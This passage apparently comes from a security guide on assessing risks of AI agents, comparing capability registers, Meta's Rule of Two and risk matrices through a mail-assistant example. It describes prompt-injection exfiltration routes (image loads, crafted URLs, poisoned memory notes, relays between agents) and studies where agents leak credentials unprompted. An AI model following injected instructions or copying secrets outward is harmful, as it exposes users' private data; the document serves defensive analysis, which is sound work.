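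The most important hazard of the change is that confidential material could leave the organisation, and none of these new entries covers it. The register lists this hazard under the capability to read data, which the assistant had from the start. The table shows how the relevant entries change.

| Entry in the register | Read-only assistant | Assistant with the send tool |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of sensitive data through file or database access | Present, with low impact, as only the employee sees the summary | Present, with high impact, as a message can carry a contract to an outsider |
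| Prompt injection via malicious files or data | Present, with limited impact, as the result is a bad summary | Present, with high impact, as an attacker can make the assistant send mail |
| Misrepresentation of authorship | Absent | New |
| Inaccurate promises or statements in official communications | Absent | New |
| Unauthorised execution of business transactions | Absent | New, if the developer counts accepting an offer by email |

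If a developer fills in only the new rows, both of the old hazards will stay below the threshold for requiring controls, even though their ratings are no longer right. A developer who repeats the whole assessment should notice the outdated ratings, so the organisation can prevent this mistake by requiring developers to rate every entry again whenever the list of capabilities changes.

The controls for official communication are also an imperfect fit. Going by their wording, they include human approval for messages on sensitive matters and message templates (both Level 0), another channel where recipients can seek clarification (Level 1), and a statement that an AI system wrote the message (Level 2). Templates would help a good deal, because an assistant that can only fill in standard replies has few ways to leak a contract, but they would also remove much of the reason for having the assistant.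 Limiting who may receive a message is probably the simplest protection available, but none of the 88 controls in the draft register specifically does this.

The result also depends on how developers interpret the labels. Khoo and colleagues define official communication more narrowly than the developer guide does, as publishing messages that formally represent the organisation to outsiders without human oversight. An assistant that writes only to people inside the organisation would not qualify. Its developer might instead classify sending under "other programmatic interfaces", which covers systems that software reaches through an API (a defined way for one program to call another). That category has one entry, on the incorrect use of unfamiliar interfaces.

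Another developer, also following the instructions, could reasonably put the mailbox in the same category, since the assistant reads it through an API too. The list would then have 26 entries instead of 31, and it would omit those on sensitive data exposure and injection through files. Some baseline entries touch on injection, but nothing on the form would point directly to the main route for a leak.

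### Two questionnaires without a register of capabilities

Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* is much shorter. It consists of seven questions, which ask whether the agent:

- has its own identity, with access only to what it needs;
- keeps a record of its actions;
- lets people oversee actions that involve critical systems or sensitive data;
- runs on a model with built-in protection against attacks;
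- has guardrails on how it uses its tools;
- screens its inputs and outputs;
- has been through tests for prompt injection.

The resulting report covers two hazards, "rogue actions" and the disclosure of sensitive data, and lists the controls already in place and those that need consideration.

All seven questions are about controls, not about what the agent can do. When the mail assistant gains the send tool, only the answer on human oversight clearly has to change, because the employee no longer sends each reply personally. Yet the report names the assistant's two main hazards more directly than the new entries in ARC's register do. The report lists only two broad hazards, so a developer is unlikely to miss either, but still has to work out how they would arise in a particular system. Google presents the assessment as a way to start conversations, and it is better suited to that than to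 approving a change.

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (September 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. It has a long list of mostly open questions in nine categories, including finance, fairness, security, and the ability of affected people to contest a decision. One question is whether the organisation is vulnerable to attack in new ways. A team from different fields discusses the questions and records the hazards in a workbook, scoring each from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. The workbook multiplies the two scores, and a dashboard shows the system's overall profile.

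Open questions can uncover hazards that nobody has put in a register. The guidance tells teams to consider as many scenarios as possible, however unlikely, and describes its list of questions as a starting point. But it has no row that connects sending mail with leaking documents, so somebody on the mail assistant's team has to think of that hazard. A good security engineer would do so quickly, but a team without one might work through the questions for an afternoon and still miss it. ARC's main advantage is that it reduces this dependence on expertise, though only for hazards that are already in the register.

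### Hazards that the register leaves out

The register keeps only hazards supported by research or industry cases. Otherwise it could fill up with speculation, and developers would stop reading it carefully. But new kinds of tool will tend to have short lists, because researchers have had little time to study them and few organisations have had accidents with them. The catch-all category for other programmatic interfaces, where many unusual tools would end up, has a single entry. A developer could easily take a short list as a sign of low risk.

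The same lack of evidence can also lower the ratings. Khoo and colleagues rate the likelihood that Researcher will leak personal information at 3, partly because nobody had shown that the known attacks work on web search agents. They rate the likelihood that failures can't be traced at 2, partly because nobody had demonstrated this problem in a research agent. A new hazard may therefore be hard to add to the register and, once added, be rated too low to pass the threshold. But they don't always lower a rating for lack of evidence. They rate the likelihood of controversial content at 4, despite a lack of systematic academic evidence, because it is easy to produce.

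Because each capability has its own list, the register also has no obvious place to record a hazard that needs two capabilities at once. Khoo and colleagues recognise these "combinatorial risks" and leave them to the assessment of residual risk, so a leak that requires both reading and sending may only come up in that last step, for which the developer has no list or template.

Broad labels cause a different kind of omission. The label "file and data management", for example, covers both opening a document and deleting a database. The rating can make up for this when a system has only one such tool. In the fact-checking example, GovTech Singapore gives file deletion the lowest rating because the system can only read.

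Suppose the developers of the mail assistant later add a tool that deletes old messages. They have already ticked "file and data management", so the new tool adds no capability and no entries to the form. The deletion risk keeps the low rating it was given when the assistant could only read messages. An inventory that records "read messages" and "delete messages" separately would show the change. GovTech Singapore encourages organisations to add such subcategories where they face close regulation or where similar activities carry different risks. A hospital might separate communication with patients from support for clinical decisions. Each subcategory makes the form longer, so it makes most sense to add them where a tool can change or send something that the organisation couldn't easily recover.

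Another weakness is that the procedure can leave existing controls off the list of required ones. In the detailed ratings for Researcher, the hazard of untrusted text entering the system's instructions gets a likelihood of 1 because Researcher already uses delimiters, which are markers that separate a user's text from the instructions. Delimiters are also the register's Level 0 control for this hazard. But the low rating puts the hazard below the threshold, and the team lists required controls only for hazards above it. A later developer could therefore remove the delimiters without contradicting any requirement on the form.

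Using a trusted model supplier is likewise both the reason for rating a compromised model as unlikely and one of the controls for that hazard. To avoid this problem, a team can rate each hazard as if there were no controls, or keep a list of the controls each low rating depends on.

### Updating the register

The owners of an incomplete register can add to it. Khoo and colleagues call their register a draft that needs continual updating, and GovTech Singapore tells governance teams to treat the framework as a "living document". Before adopting it across the organisation, teams should try it on two or three different systems and adjust the threshold if it excludes critical hazards or keeps too many trivial ones. Developers can also add hazards by considering the worst thing that could happen if a capability malfunctioned or somebody misused it.

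When one team discovers a new attack, the organisation can add it to a central register for every later team to see, whereas an expert's private knowledge may leave with the expert. Pooling information between organisations would help further. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages government departments to keep central logs of AI risks and share them with the Government Digital Service and a team in the science and technology department.

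Still, somebody has to discover a hazard before anyone can add it, and sometimes an accident will reveal it. Updates also don't automatically apply to systems that are already running. GovTech describes changes as applying to all future assessments, so an agent that passed last spring keeps its old approval until something triggers a new assessment. A new entry in the register should trigger one for every system that has the relevant capability. These systems are easy to find if the register links systems to capabilities.

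Mistakes in a central register spread to its users just as improvements do. Some rows in the paper's list of controls appear to be misaligned, so that advice about ranking search results is listed next to prompt injection through malicious files. A developer who understands the hazard would notice the mismatch, but the framework is meant for people who may not understand it.

To speed up the process, the designers have also built a web application, described in *ARCvisor* (Foo, Khoo and Lee, 2025). The user enters a description of a system or a link to its code. A language model suggests which capabilities apply, the software looks up the hazards, and another model proposes ratings with reasons. The user checks and edits the results at each stage and can export a report. The register is stored in structured files, so updates to those files apply to every later assessment.

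In a small pilot within the agency, participants gave the tool an average of 4.8 out of 5 for usability and 4.4 for accuracy, and all agreed that it cut the time for an assessment by more than half. One participant reported that it had missed a capability of his system. Missing a capability is more serious than a single incorrect risk rating, because the assessment then omits every hazard attached only to that capability.

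Foo and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and that the tool may miss some risks. They still see early signs that it will cover risks better than manual methods. The reported results don't establish this, because they compare the tool with manual assessment only on time. GovTech Singapore's *Comparison to other frameworks* states that ARC lacks formal empirical evaluation and operational data from deployed systems. The pilot does little to fill this gap, because it asked participants whether the tool had found all the "intuitively obvious" risks and so could not show how many less obvious ones were missing from the register.

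## Rules that forbid combinations of capabilities

The mail assistant can leak a contract only if it can both read and send, so a register organised by single capabilities can miss the leak. A combination rule addresses this by naming a few properties that are dangerous together. The assessor answers a few yes-or-no questions and doesn't need to rate anything.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, described the best-known of these combinations. Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warned users about agents with three features:

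- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, which means any way for text or images under an attacker's control to reach the model;
- the ability to communicate with the outside world in a way that could carry the data out.

An attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent with all three capabilities steal its user's data, without access to the user's computer. Email makes this particularly easy, since anyone who knows the user's address can put text in the mailbox.

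Willison was writing mainly for people who combine tools themselves. When researchers find a leak like this in a finished product, the vendor usually fixes it by blocking the route through which data leaves. The Model Context Protocol makes it easy for users to connect one vendor's mail tool to another's web tool, and no vendor can make that fix for them. Willison is also deeply suspicious of products that claim to filter out malicious instructions. A filter that catches 95% of attacks still fails against someone who can keep rewording the attack until it works. He advises users to avoid the combination entirely.

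### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025, Meta turned this warning into a rule for developers. It borrowed the form from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes the original guideline, which dates from 2019 and tells programmers to pick no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's version has three properties for agents:

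- *Untrusted input*: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- *Sensitive access*: the agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- *Outward action*: the agent can change state or communicate externally. (To change state is to alter something, for example by deleting a file or making a booking.)

An agent may have at most two of these three properties within a session. A new session starts with a fresh context window, which is the text available to the model when it decides what to do. The rule restricts only one of the eight possible combinations, the one with all three properties.

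An agent may still combine all three properties in one session if the task needs them, but it must not operate autonomously and needs supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta doesn't define "reliable". A check that the recipient is on a fixed list would plausibly qualify, because no wording in an email can change the list. A second language model that reviews the agent's actions is more doubtful, since it may have to read the same malicious text. Meta is researching oversight agents of this kind but currently prefers conventional software guardrails and human approval.

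An agent may also switch from one permitted pair to another during a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts by browsing the internet without access to anything sensitive. It then gains access to internal systems and loses the ability to communicate. The switch has to be one-way because the web pages are still in the agent's context. If the agent regained its web access after reading an internal document, an instruction on one of those pages could make it send the document out.

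Meta describes the attack as a chain that runs from untrusted input to sensitive access to outward action, but the first two steps can happen in either order. Suppose the mail assistant opens a contract and then a malicious message. The contract is already in its context, so the message only needs to include instructions for where to send it. To prevent theft, the software around the agent could therefore check each outgoing message and, if the session has already taken in both private data and untrusted text, block it or ask a person to approve it. The model can't do this check itself because it may already be following the attacker's instructions.

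### Three ways to bring the mail assistant within the rule

The read-only assistant has untrusted input and sensitive access, because it reads mail from strangers and can search the whole mailbox. The send tool adds outward action. The developers' proposal lets the tool send mail to any recipient without showing the employee a draft, which clearly breaks the rule.

Meta gives three ways for its hypothetical Email-Bot to comply, each of which removes one property. The table adapts them to the mail assistant.

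| Property removed | Change to the assistant | What the employee loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads only messages from trusted senders | Summaries of mail from new customers and other strangers, and replies to it |
| Sensitive access | It sees only the message it is answering, and replies from a separate account | Replies that draw on earlier correspondence or come from the employee's own address |
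| Outward action | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after the employee has checked the draft | Automatic replies to most outsiders, or the time it takes to check them |

Restricting the senders is difficult. The restriction has to cover the search tool as well as new mail, because the mailbox still contains old messages from strangers. A trusted colleague can also forward a stranger's message, and an attacker may have taken over a trusted account. Meta's example of an internal coding agent handles this better because it filters everything the agent reads by author.

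Removing access to sensitive data reduces an agent's usefulness the most. For Email-Bot, Meta suggests a test environment with no sensitive data, which is useful to developers but doesn't help employees answer their mail. A practical version might reply to general enquiries using published information, but that would be a different product from an assistant that manages an employee's inbox.

Restricting sending is probably the best choice for most offices. The assistant could send messages to colleagues automatically and save messages to anyone else as drafts for the employee to approve. The employee would still get the summaries and most of the help with writing. However, an employee who approves forty drafts a day may stop reading them.

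### The argument for the rule

The argument has four premises:

1. To steal data by prompt injection, an attacker needs the agent to read malicious text, reach private data and send that data out.
2. Removing any one of these steps prevents the theft.
3. An assessor can recognise each property before the agent runs.
4. Sessions are separate, so text from one session can't affect the next.

The first two premises are close to true by definition, as long as "send" covers every way data can leave. They hold however skilled the attacker is and however easily the model is manipulated, which gives a combination rule an advantage over a filter, whose protection depends on how well it detects attacks. But both premises concern data theft, and an agent with only two of the properties can do other kinds of harm. The other two premises depend on the people who build and assess the agent, and are much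 less reliable.

### Harm from only two properties

The lethal trifecta covers only data theft. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed Meta's rule because it also covers changes of state, and therefore other kinds of damage. On reflection, he objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. He noted that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple.

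Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that sensitive access covers any sensitive system as well as private data. An agent without sensitive access can freely write to and communicate with other systems, but only those that don't matter to the user's security. It might run in a sandbox isolated from anything in production. Meta also changed the label on the pairs from "safe" to "lower risk".

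The reply answers most of the objection, but it depends on a broad reading of "sensitive". On that reading, a payment tool counts as both sensitive access and outward action, so an agent that has one needs supervision as soon as it reads anything untrusted. The employee's mail account is also a sensitive system, because people act on messages sent from it, so the version of the assistant without sensitive access needs a separate account. A developer who took "sensitive" to mean "confidential" could remove the assistant's access to old mail, let it keep sending in the employee's name, and wrongly conclude that it complies.

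An agent with both untrusted input and sensitive access can also cause harm when it can't act. A malicious message might lead the assistant to report in its summary that a supplier has changed its bank details, and the employee might then pay the attacker. Meta treats misinformation in an agent's response as a lower-consequence outcome that the rule doesn't cover. That is reasonable for most summaries, but much less so when someone uses the summary to make a payment.

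Meta lists several hazards that the rule doesn't address, including agents' mistakes, hallucinations, excessive privileges, spam, and the help an agent might give to an attacker. It presents the rule as a supplement to established security principles such as least privilege (giving a system only the access it needs), which is a fair answer to the criticism that the rule misses these hazards. But an approver who sees "complies with the Rule of Two" on a form may take it as a general clearance.

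### Leaks without an attacker

The remaining pair is sensitive access and outward action. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents with both capabilities copy secrets to places where they don't belong. They gave agents eight tool servers for files, databases, a web browser and other common functions. They planted fake credentials in the agents' working environment, then used software to search for the same strings in whatever the agents wrote elsewhere. The experiment had no attacker, and every server was trustworthy.

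The main benchmark had 147 tasks and produced 3,615 recorded runs from five models. In some tasks, an instruction such as "copy everything" required the agent to copy the credentials. Li and colleagues counted these cases separately. They called a leak "policy-violating" only if the agent could have produced what the task asked for, such as a summary, report or script, without including the credentials.

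In runs of this second kind, the rate of policy-violating leaks was 11.5% for GPT-5.2, 13.5% for GPT-5.4, 27.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 36.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 41.3% for MiniMax-M2.7. MiniMax-M2.7 was also the best of the five at completing tasks, so a team choosing a model on usefulness alone could have picked the one that leaked most.

The type of task seemed to matter even more than the model. GPT-5.4 leaked credentials in 66.7% of the policy-relevant runs where it saved material from a browser, but in none where it moved material between files. Li and colleagues suggest that browser pages are harder to handle because they arrive as undivided text, whereas an agent querying a database can leave out the password column.

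They also tested ways to reduce the leaks:

- *A general reminder about privacy* achieved little. It cut GPT-5.4's overall leak rate by 19% in relative terms, MiniMax-M2.7's by 5% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's not at all.
- *Detailed instructions with examples of safe outputs* worked much better. GPT-5.4's policy-violating rate fell from 13.9% to 0.3%, and it remained about as useful. The same instructions worked less well on MiniMax-M2.7, which still leaked in 26.9% of runs, counting both kinds of leak.
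- *A software guard that tracked the secrets* and acted when the agent tried to write them elsewhere reduced leaks from 79.5% to 51.3% in browser tasks. This was a pilot with one model and 39 pairs of runs.

The rates don't predict how often an office assistant would leak. The researchers designed the tasks themselves and placed secrets where agents were likely to come across them. They didn't test email, and many of the leaks went from one internal location to another, which is less serious than sending a secret to a stranger. But the software detected only exact copies, so it would have missed a secret that an agent paraphrased or encoded.

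The study gives a reason to restrict whom the mail assistant can write to rather than whose messages it can read. If it reads only colleagues' messages, it is harder to attack, but it could still include a confidential price in an email to a customer. If it can write only to colleagues, it is much less likely to leak the price to an outsider, whether or not someone attacks it.

### Recognising the properties in advance

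The rule depends on correct answers to its three questions, and the question about outward action is the hardest. Willison calls the ways for a tool to pass data out "almost limitless". Any tool that makes a web request can do it, including one that only loads an image. Even a tool meant only for reading web pages can send out stolen text in the address it requests. A search query can do the same if it reaches an attacker's server. Data can also leave through an approved website if the site lets anyone open an account and upload files.

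Even an agent's emails to its own user can be an outgoing channel. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes a Microsoft product whose agent could email its user without approval, and images in those emails could transmit data when the user opened them.

The read-only mail assistant might have the same problem. It has no send tool, but if the window that displays its summaries loads images from outside addresses, the assistant already has all three properties. An assessor who checked only the list of tools would miss this, because the window is not on it. The form should therefore include a question about what could make the system, or any program that displays its output, contact an outside address.

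Developers can close many of these channels. Meta's hypothetical travel assistant, for instance, may open only web addresses that come from trusted sources, never ones it has constructed itself. This is a good control if the sources are trustworthy, but if an attacker can supply the list of links, the agent's choice of link can still reveal information.

Private data can be easy to overlook too. Duffield, writing about coding agents, points out that the bug report an agent receives may contain private data. An agent with no access to customer records could still receive one that somebody pasted into the task. In Duffield's workflow, a person passes the report to the agent and can remove anything confidential first. An assessor who looks only at permissions would miss the need for this step.

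Meta suggests that tools could declare which of the three properties they involve, so that the software around an agent could allow a call, block it or request approval. This would save a lot of work, but whoever runs the tool's server would supply the declarations, so an organisation would still have to check them and notice when they change.

### Tools that complete one another

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied how these properties are distributed among real tools. They collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 public MCP servers and looked for three abilities that closely match the lethal trifecta: fetching outside text, reading private data and sending text out. A language model classified each tool from its description, and three reviewers checked the results. This first stage flagged 5,666 tools (46%) as potentially risky.

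The researchers then ran the tools in a real application, planting test data where they could, and confirmed at least one of the abilities in 1,062 tools (8.7%). The gap between the two figures is large, probably in part because some descriptions made tools look riskier than they were. But about 30% of the servers required hard-to-obtain access tokens for outside services, and others didn't run reliably, so tools that the researchers couldn't confirm may still be risky.

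The classification also tests whether people can recognise the properties. The three reviewers applied the same definitions to the same tools, and their agreement scored 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is respectable, but they still disagreed sometimes. Developers filling in a form alone would probably recognise the properties less reliably.

Of the 1,062 confirmed tools, 1,043 had one of the three abilities, 17 had two, and two had all three. A rule applied to one tool at a time would therefore stop only two tools out of 12,230. Yet 487 of the tools could fetch outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send text out, which gives more than 37 million ways to choose one of each. Nobody will install most of these sets, but an organisation can easily assemble one by accident, because a different team may add the last tool months after the others. The rule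 has to apply to the agent's whole set of tools every time somebody adds a tool.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether such sets work in practice. They built ten, most by randomly pairing tools from different servers, and attacked each one ten times in Cursor, a code editor, with automatic execution switched on. Of the 100 attacks, 36 succeeded, which indicates how likely a single malicious message is to work. For an attacker who can try repeatedly, the more relevant result is that nine of the ten sets leaked private data at least once.

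One of the ten sets closely resembles the mail assistant with its send tool. It used a single Microsoft 365 server to read a malicious email, list older messages and send them to the attacker, and it succeeded three times out of ten. The only set that never worked combined web scraping, work plans and the names of music collections. The researchers think these tools were too unrelated for the model to use them together. The Rule of Two is too simple to account for this difference, so it treats both sets alike.

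### Sessions, memory and other agents

The limit of two properties applies within a session, on the assumption that a new session starts clean. But some agents keep notes from one session to the next. Suppose an agent reads untrusted mail on Monday and saves a note that contains an attacker's instruction. On Tuesday it reads its notes, opens private files and sends messages. Each session appears to stay within the limit, but the attacker's instruction could make the agent leak private data on Tuesday.

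One commentator on Meta's post asked whether "change state" includes an agent's own internal state. He or she guessed that it didn't, but thought the question would be crucial for agents with a persistent scratch pad. The safest answer is to label stored text by where it came from. A note from a session with untrusted input would then count as untrusted in every later session, so a later session that used the note and already had the other two properties would need supervision.

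The mail assistant has a kind of memory even without a notes feature, because it can search the mailbox. If it saves drafts there, it may later mistake them for the employee's words. A filter that allows everything from the employee would then also allow text that the assistant wrote under an attacker's influence.

Two agents that each comply with the rule can also have the forbidden combination between them. Suppose one department's assistant reads mail from anyone but can write only to colleagues, while another department's reads only colleagues' mail but can write to anyone. An outsider could send the first assistant an instruction that it passes on to the second, which accepts it because it comes from a colleague. This would be harder than an ordinary injection because the instruction has to influence two models in turn. But neither department's form would show the problem, so somebody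 has to compare the forms for agents that can write to each other.

### Lockdown Mode

A developer can also offer a product setting that removes one of the properties. OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT in February 2026 and was offering it to personal accounts by June. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes it as deterministically disabling tools that an attacker could use to extract data. For example, it limits web browsing to cached pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. ChatGPT can still read untrusted text and private data, but it has far fewer ways to send data out.

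Willison approves of this design because the limits don't depend on an AI system that an attacker could manipulate. He also infers from Lockdown Mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect users against determined attackers. OpenAI considers the mode unnecessary for most people and acknowledges on its help page, *Lockdown Mode*, that the mode disables or limits some useful features.

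Lockdown Mode also shows how hard it is to remove a property completely, even for a company that controls the whole product. OpenAI warned that connected apps, new techniques and "unforeseen combinations of capabilities" may still pose a risk, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*. A malicious instruction in an uploaded file can still lead to wrong answers because the mode blocks only the last step of a data theft, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more*.

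An organisation could similarly offer two versions of its mail assistant, one with the send tool and one without. Lockdown Mode is optional, so it protects only people who realise they need it, but an employer can assign the versions by role. Staff who handle contracts or personnel files could get the version that can't send, and staff who answer routine enquiries from a shared mailbox could get the one that can.

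### Whether better models make the rule unnecessary

Meta intends the rule to apply only until research allows developers to "reliably detect and refuse prompt injection". Meta doesn't specify how reliable the detection would have to be, or who would decide.

The evidence for keeping the rule was strong when Meta published it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which Willison summarises in his post on the rule, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The original papers for most of these defences reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When attackers could adapt to each defence, more than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of them. Human attackers in a competition with 500 participants defeated all 12. A good result on a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence of how a defence will perform against someone who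 keeps trying.

Some models have since become much harder to fool. Zhao and colleagues tested seven models with the same set of tools, using three styles of malicious instruction in up to five applications. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while attacks on DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more than 70% of the time. The attacks weren't adapted to each model, so the perfect scores may overstate how well the two strongest models resist attack. The comparison still shows that an organisation can greatly change its exposure by switching models while keeping the same tools.

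Anthropic has gone further and claimed that its coding agent largely overcomes the problem, based on a commissioned test in July 2026 in which no attack succeeded. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He also doubts that any model could recognise every malicious instruction, because some look ordinary. For instance, a software package's documentation might tell the reader to install a second package that steals data. The instruction alone doesn't show that the second package is malicious, so the model would need that information from another source to refuse.

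The case for treating the rule as absolute is weaker than it was in 2025, at least for the strongest models, but it is too early to drop the rule for an assistant with access to a whole mailbox. One successful injection could expose years of correspondence, and an attacker can send as many messages as they like. Better resistance to injection also wouldn't prevent the leaks that Li and colleagues found, since the agents in their study exposed credentials without any malicious instructions.

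As models improve, an organisation could relax the supervision gradually. It might first let the assistant reply automatically to established customers, using standard wording, and keep human checks for attachments and new recipients. The approval for each exception should name the model it relies on, so that the exception lapses if the organisation switches models.

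## Scores, risk matrices and cut-offs

A combination rule needs only yes-or-no answers. Most procedures also require ratings of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and a method for turning those ratings into a decision. Two organisations can agree on every rating and still reach opposite decisions if they use different methods.

### From ratings to a decision

The most familiar method is the risk matrix, a grid with levels of likelihood along one side and levels of impact along the other. The designers colour the cells in advance, usually green for acceptable risks, yellow for risks to monitor or reduce, and red for risks that need action. An assessor rates a hazard's likelihood and impact, then reads off the colour of the matching cell.

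Many organisations multiply the two ratings instead, which gives a score from 1 to 25. The UK government's toolkit uses this method, and a Singapore government framework for agentic AI calls for assessing likelihood times impact before development or deployment, according to LatticeFlow AI (2026).

Procedures with many questions can use a weighted sum, in which each answer earns points and more important questions count for more. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes a weighted sum that Austria's employment office introduced in 2018 to predict who would stay unemployed. The weights came from historical data and reproduced its biases, so women scored worse than men. For new AI tools there is little historical data, so the weights are mostly based on opinion.

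A sum can also hide one serious problem among trivial ones. If the mail assistant scores 5 for its ability to send data outside the organisation and 1 on each of nine other equally weighted questions, its average is only 1.4.

The last step is to apply a cut-off. This may determine which hazards need controls, as in the ARC framework, or which tier the whole system falls into. A tier is a band of scores with a common set of requirements.

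### The Cloud Security Alliance's four factors

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) is a scheme for scoring whole systems, mainly ones that an organisation buys from a vendor. An assessor rates four factors:

- *System criticality*: how much the organisation depends on the system, and what breaks if it is unavailable, wrong or hostile.
- *Autonomy*: how far the system can act without human approval.
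- *Access permissions*: what it can read, write, execute or delegate.
- *Impact radius*: the most harm that one adverse event could plausibly cause, given the system's permissions and autonomy.

The risk score is the product of the four ratings. One passage describes a five-point scale for each factor, which would give a maximum score of 625, but the scoring table has only three levels, for a maximum of 81. In the examples, a tool that suggests marketing content gets 1 on every factor, for a score of 1. An agent that can change who has access to production systems gets 3, 2, 3 and 3, and its printed score is 48. The correct product is 54, and no combination of four ratings from the three-level scale gives 48.

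The scheme has three tiers but no scores to separate them, so an organisation has to choose its own cut-offs. This gap is more serious than the faulty arithmetic, which a reader can easily correct. The controls come from the Alliance's catalogue, which has more than 240 control objectives in 18 areas.

| Tier | Consequences of failure | What the tier requires |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor and easy to reverse | Basic privacy and access controls, a usage policy, simple tests of outputs and a periodic management review; approval may be fast-tracked |
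| Medium | Real harm or legal problems, but unlikely to be catastrophic | Most of the catalogue, including tests against attacks, control over model updates, thorough logging and a plan for AI incidents |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | All relevant controls, an independent audit at least once a year, continuous monitoring and a way for people to override or stop the system |

The Alliance's examples of low-risk systems include an agent that sorts an inbox and drafts replies, because the user would probably notice a bad draft. That reason no longer applies once the agent can send replies itself. An assessor might rate the read-only mail assistant 2 for permissions and 1 for each of the other three factors, which multiply to a score of 2. With the send tool, permissions rise to 3, since acting as a user is one of the criteria for a high rating. If criticality stays at 1 and the other two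 factors rise to 2, the score is 12.

A second assessor might point out that customers will rely on the replies, that nobody approves them, and that the mailbox contains years of contracts. Ratings of 2, 3, 3 and 3 multiply to 54, the same score as the agent that controls access to production systems. Both sets of ratings are defensible, and without published cut-offs it isn't clear whether 12 means low or medium risk.

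The factors also overlap. Impact radius already accounts for permissions and autonomy, so a single new permission can raise the score through two factors. The scheme is still right to start from the worst case, because a team then can't dismiss a severe hazard just by calling it unlikely. It is also right to have assessors keep the four separate ratings and the reasons for them, because systems with the same total can need quite different controls.

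### Why the product is not a measurement

Krisper explains that ordinal scores support only comparisons of order. Subtraction needs a scale with equal steps, such as temperature, and multiplication needs one with meaningful ratios, such as weight, money or probability.

When a risk score is the product of impact and likelihood, the ranking of two hazards can depend on how the levels are numbered. Five levels are usually numbered 1 to 5, but 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would keep them in the same order. Suppose one hazard has the highest impact and the lowest likelihood, while another has the third-lowest impact and the second-lowest likelihood. With the usual numbers, their scores are 5 and 6, so the second hazard ranks higher. With the doubling numbers, their scores are 16 and 8, so the first ranks higher.

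The usual level numbers represent financial losses particularly poorly. In GovTech Singapore's guide, impact level 3 starts at a loss of $10,000 and level 4 at $100,000. If likelihood stays the same, a loss of $100,000 is ten times larger than one of $10,000, but its risk score (likelihood times impact) is only a third higher.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a long-established engineering method, has the same problem, with three factors. Engineers list the ways a part could fail, rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the ratings into a "risk priority number". Krisper objects that the severity scale combines different kinds of effect, from annoyance to a loss of safety, and that easier detection can greatly reduce the score without reducing the hazard. The second objection is too strong where detection allows someone to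 intervene, but it applies well to the mail assistant, because finding a leaked contract in the log doesn't undo the leak.

### What Cox showed about risk matrices

A coloured matrix avoids explicit multiplication, but it must still rank hazards sensibly. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox compared matrix ratings with risk defined quantitatively as probability times impact.

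Cox's first result is that matrices have low resolution, meaning they can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Talbot (2018), who uses and recommends matrices, lists this among their limitations and elsewhere quotes Cox's illustrative figure of less than 10%. Many pairs get the same rating. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that if probability and impact are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, a matrix is no better than a coin toss for choosing the larger of two risks with the same rating.

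The second result is that a matrix can rank two hazards in the wrong order. Krisper repeats an example that Cox and colleagues based on a US military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both count as frequent, but the small leak has a negligible severity and gets a medium rating, while the large one gets a high rating. Over a week the small leaks add up to 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much. (The matrix could still be right if ten pounds at once does more damage than a steady drip. The ranking is wrong only if total volume is what matters.)

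Better colouring can't remove all such errors. Hazards with the same risk lie on a curve that slopes downwards, because a lower probability offsets a higher impact. The cells have horizontal and vertical edges, so any curve that divides larger risks from smaller ones will cut through some cells.

Cox therefore asked what a matrix could still guarantee. He proposed three requirements:

1. Every hazard in a red cell carries more risk than every hazard in a green one.
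2. A small increase in probability and impact never moves a hazard straight from green to red.
3. Hazards with equal risk get the same colour, as far as possible for the red and green cells.

With levels of equal width, these requirements make every cell in the lowest row and column green. They also leave only one possible three-colour pattern for a three-by-three or four-by-four matrix. A five-by-five matrix has two, and in the one that Krisper shows, even a 35% chance of nearly the worst outcome is green. A matrix can therefore be consistent in Cox's sense and still be useless for rare disasters. Few designers seem to check for consistency. A review of the oil industry in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, found inconsistently coloured matrices in most of the papers it examined.

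Cox's best-known result is that a risk matrix can do worse than random choice when frequency and severity are negatively correlated. Suppose both run from 0 to 1, with the boundary between low and high at 0.5, and always add up to 0.75. A hazard with frequency 0.35 and severity 0.4 is low on both scales, so it is rated low, and its risk (frequency times severity) is 0.14. A hazard with frequency 0.1 and severity 0.65 is high on one scale, so it is rated medium, but its risk is only 0.065. Every medium hazard here carries less risk than every low one, so someone who always dealt with medium hazards first would always choose wrongly.

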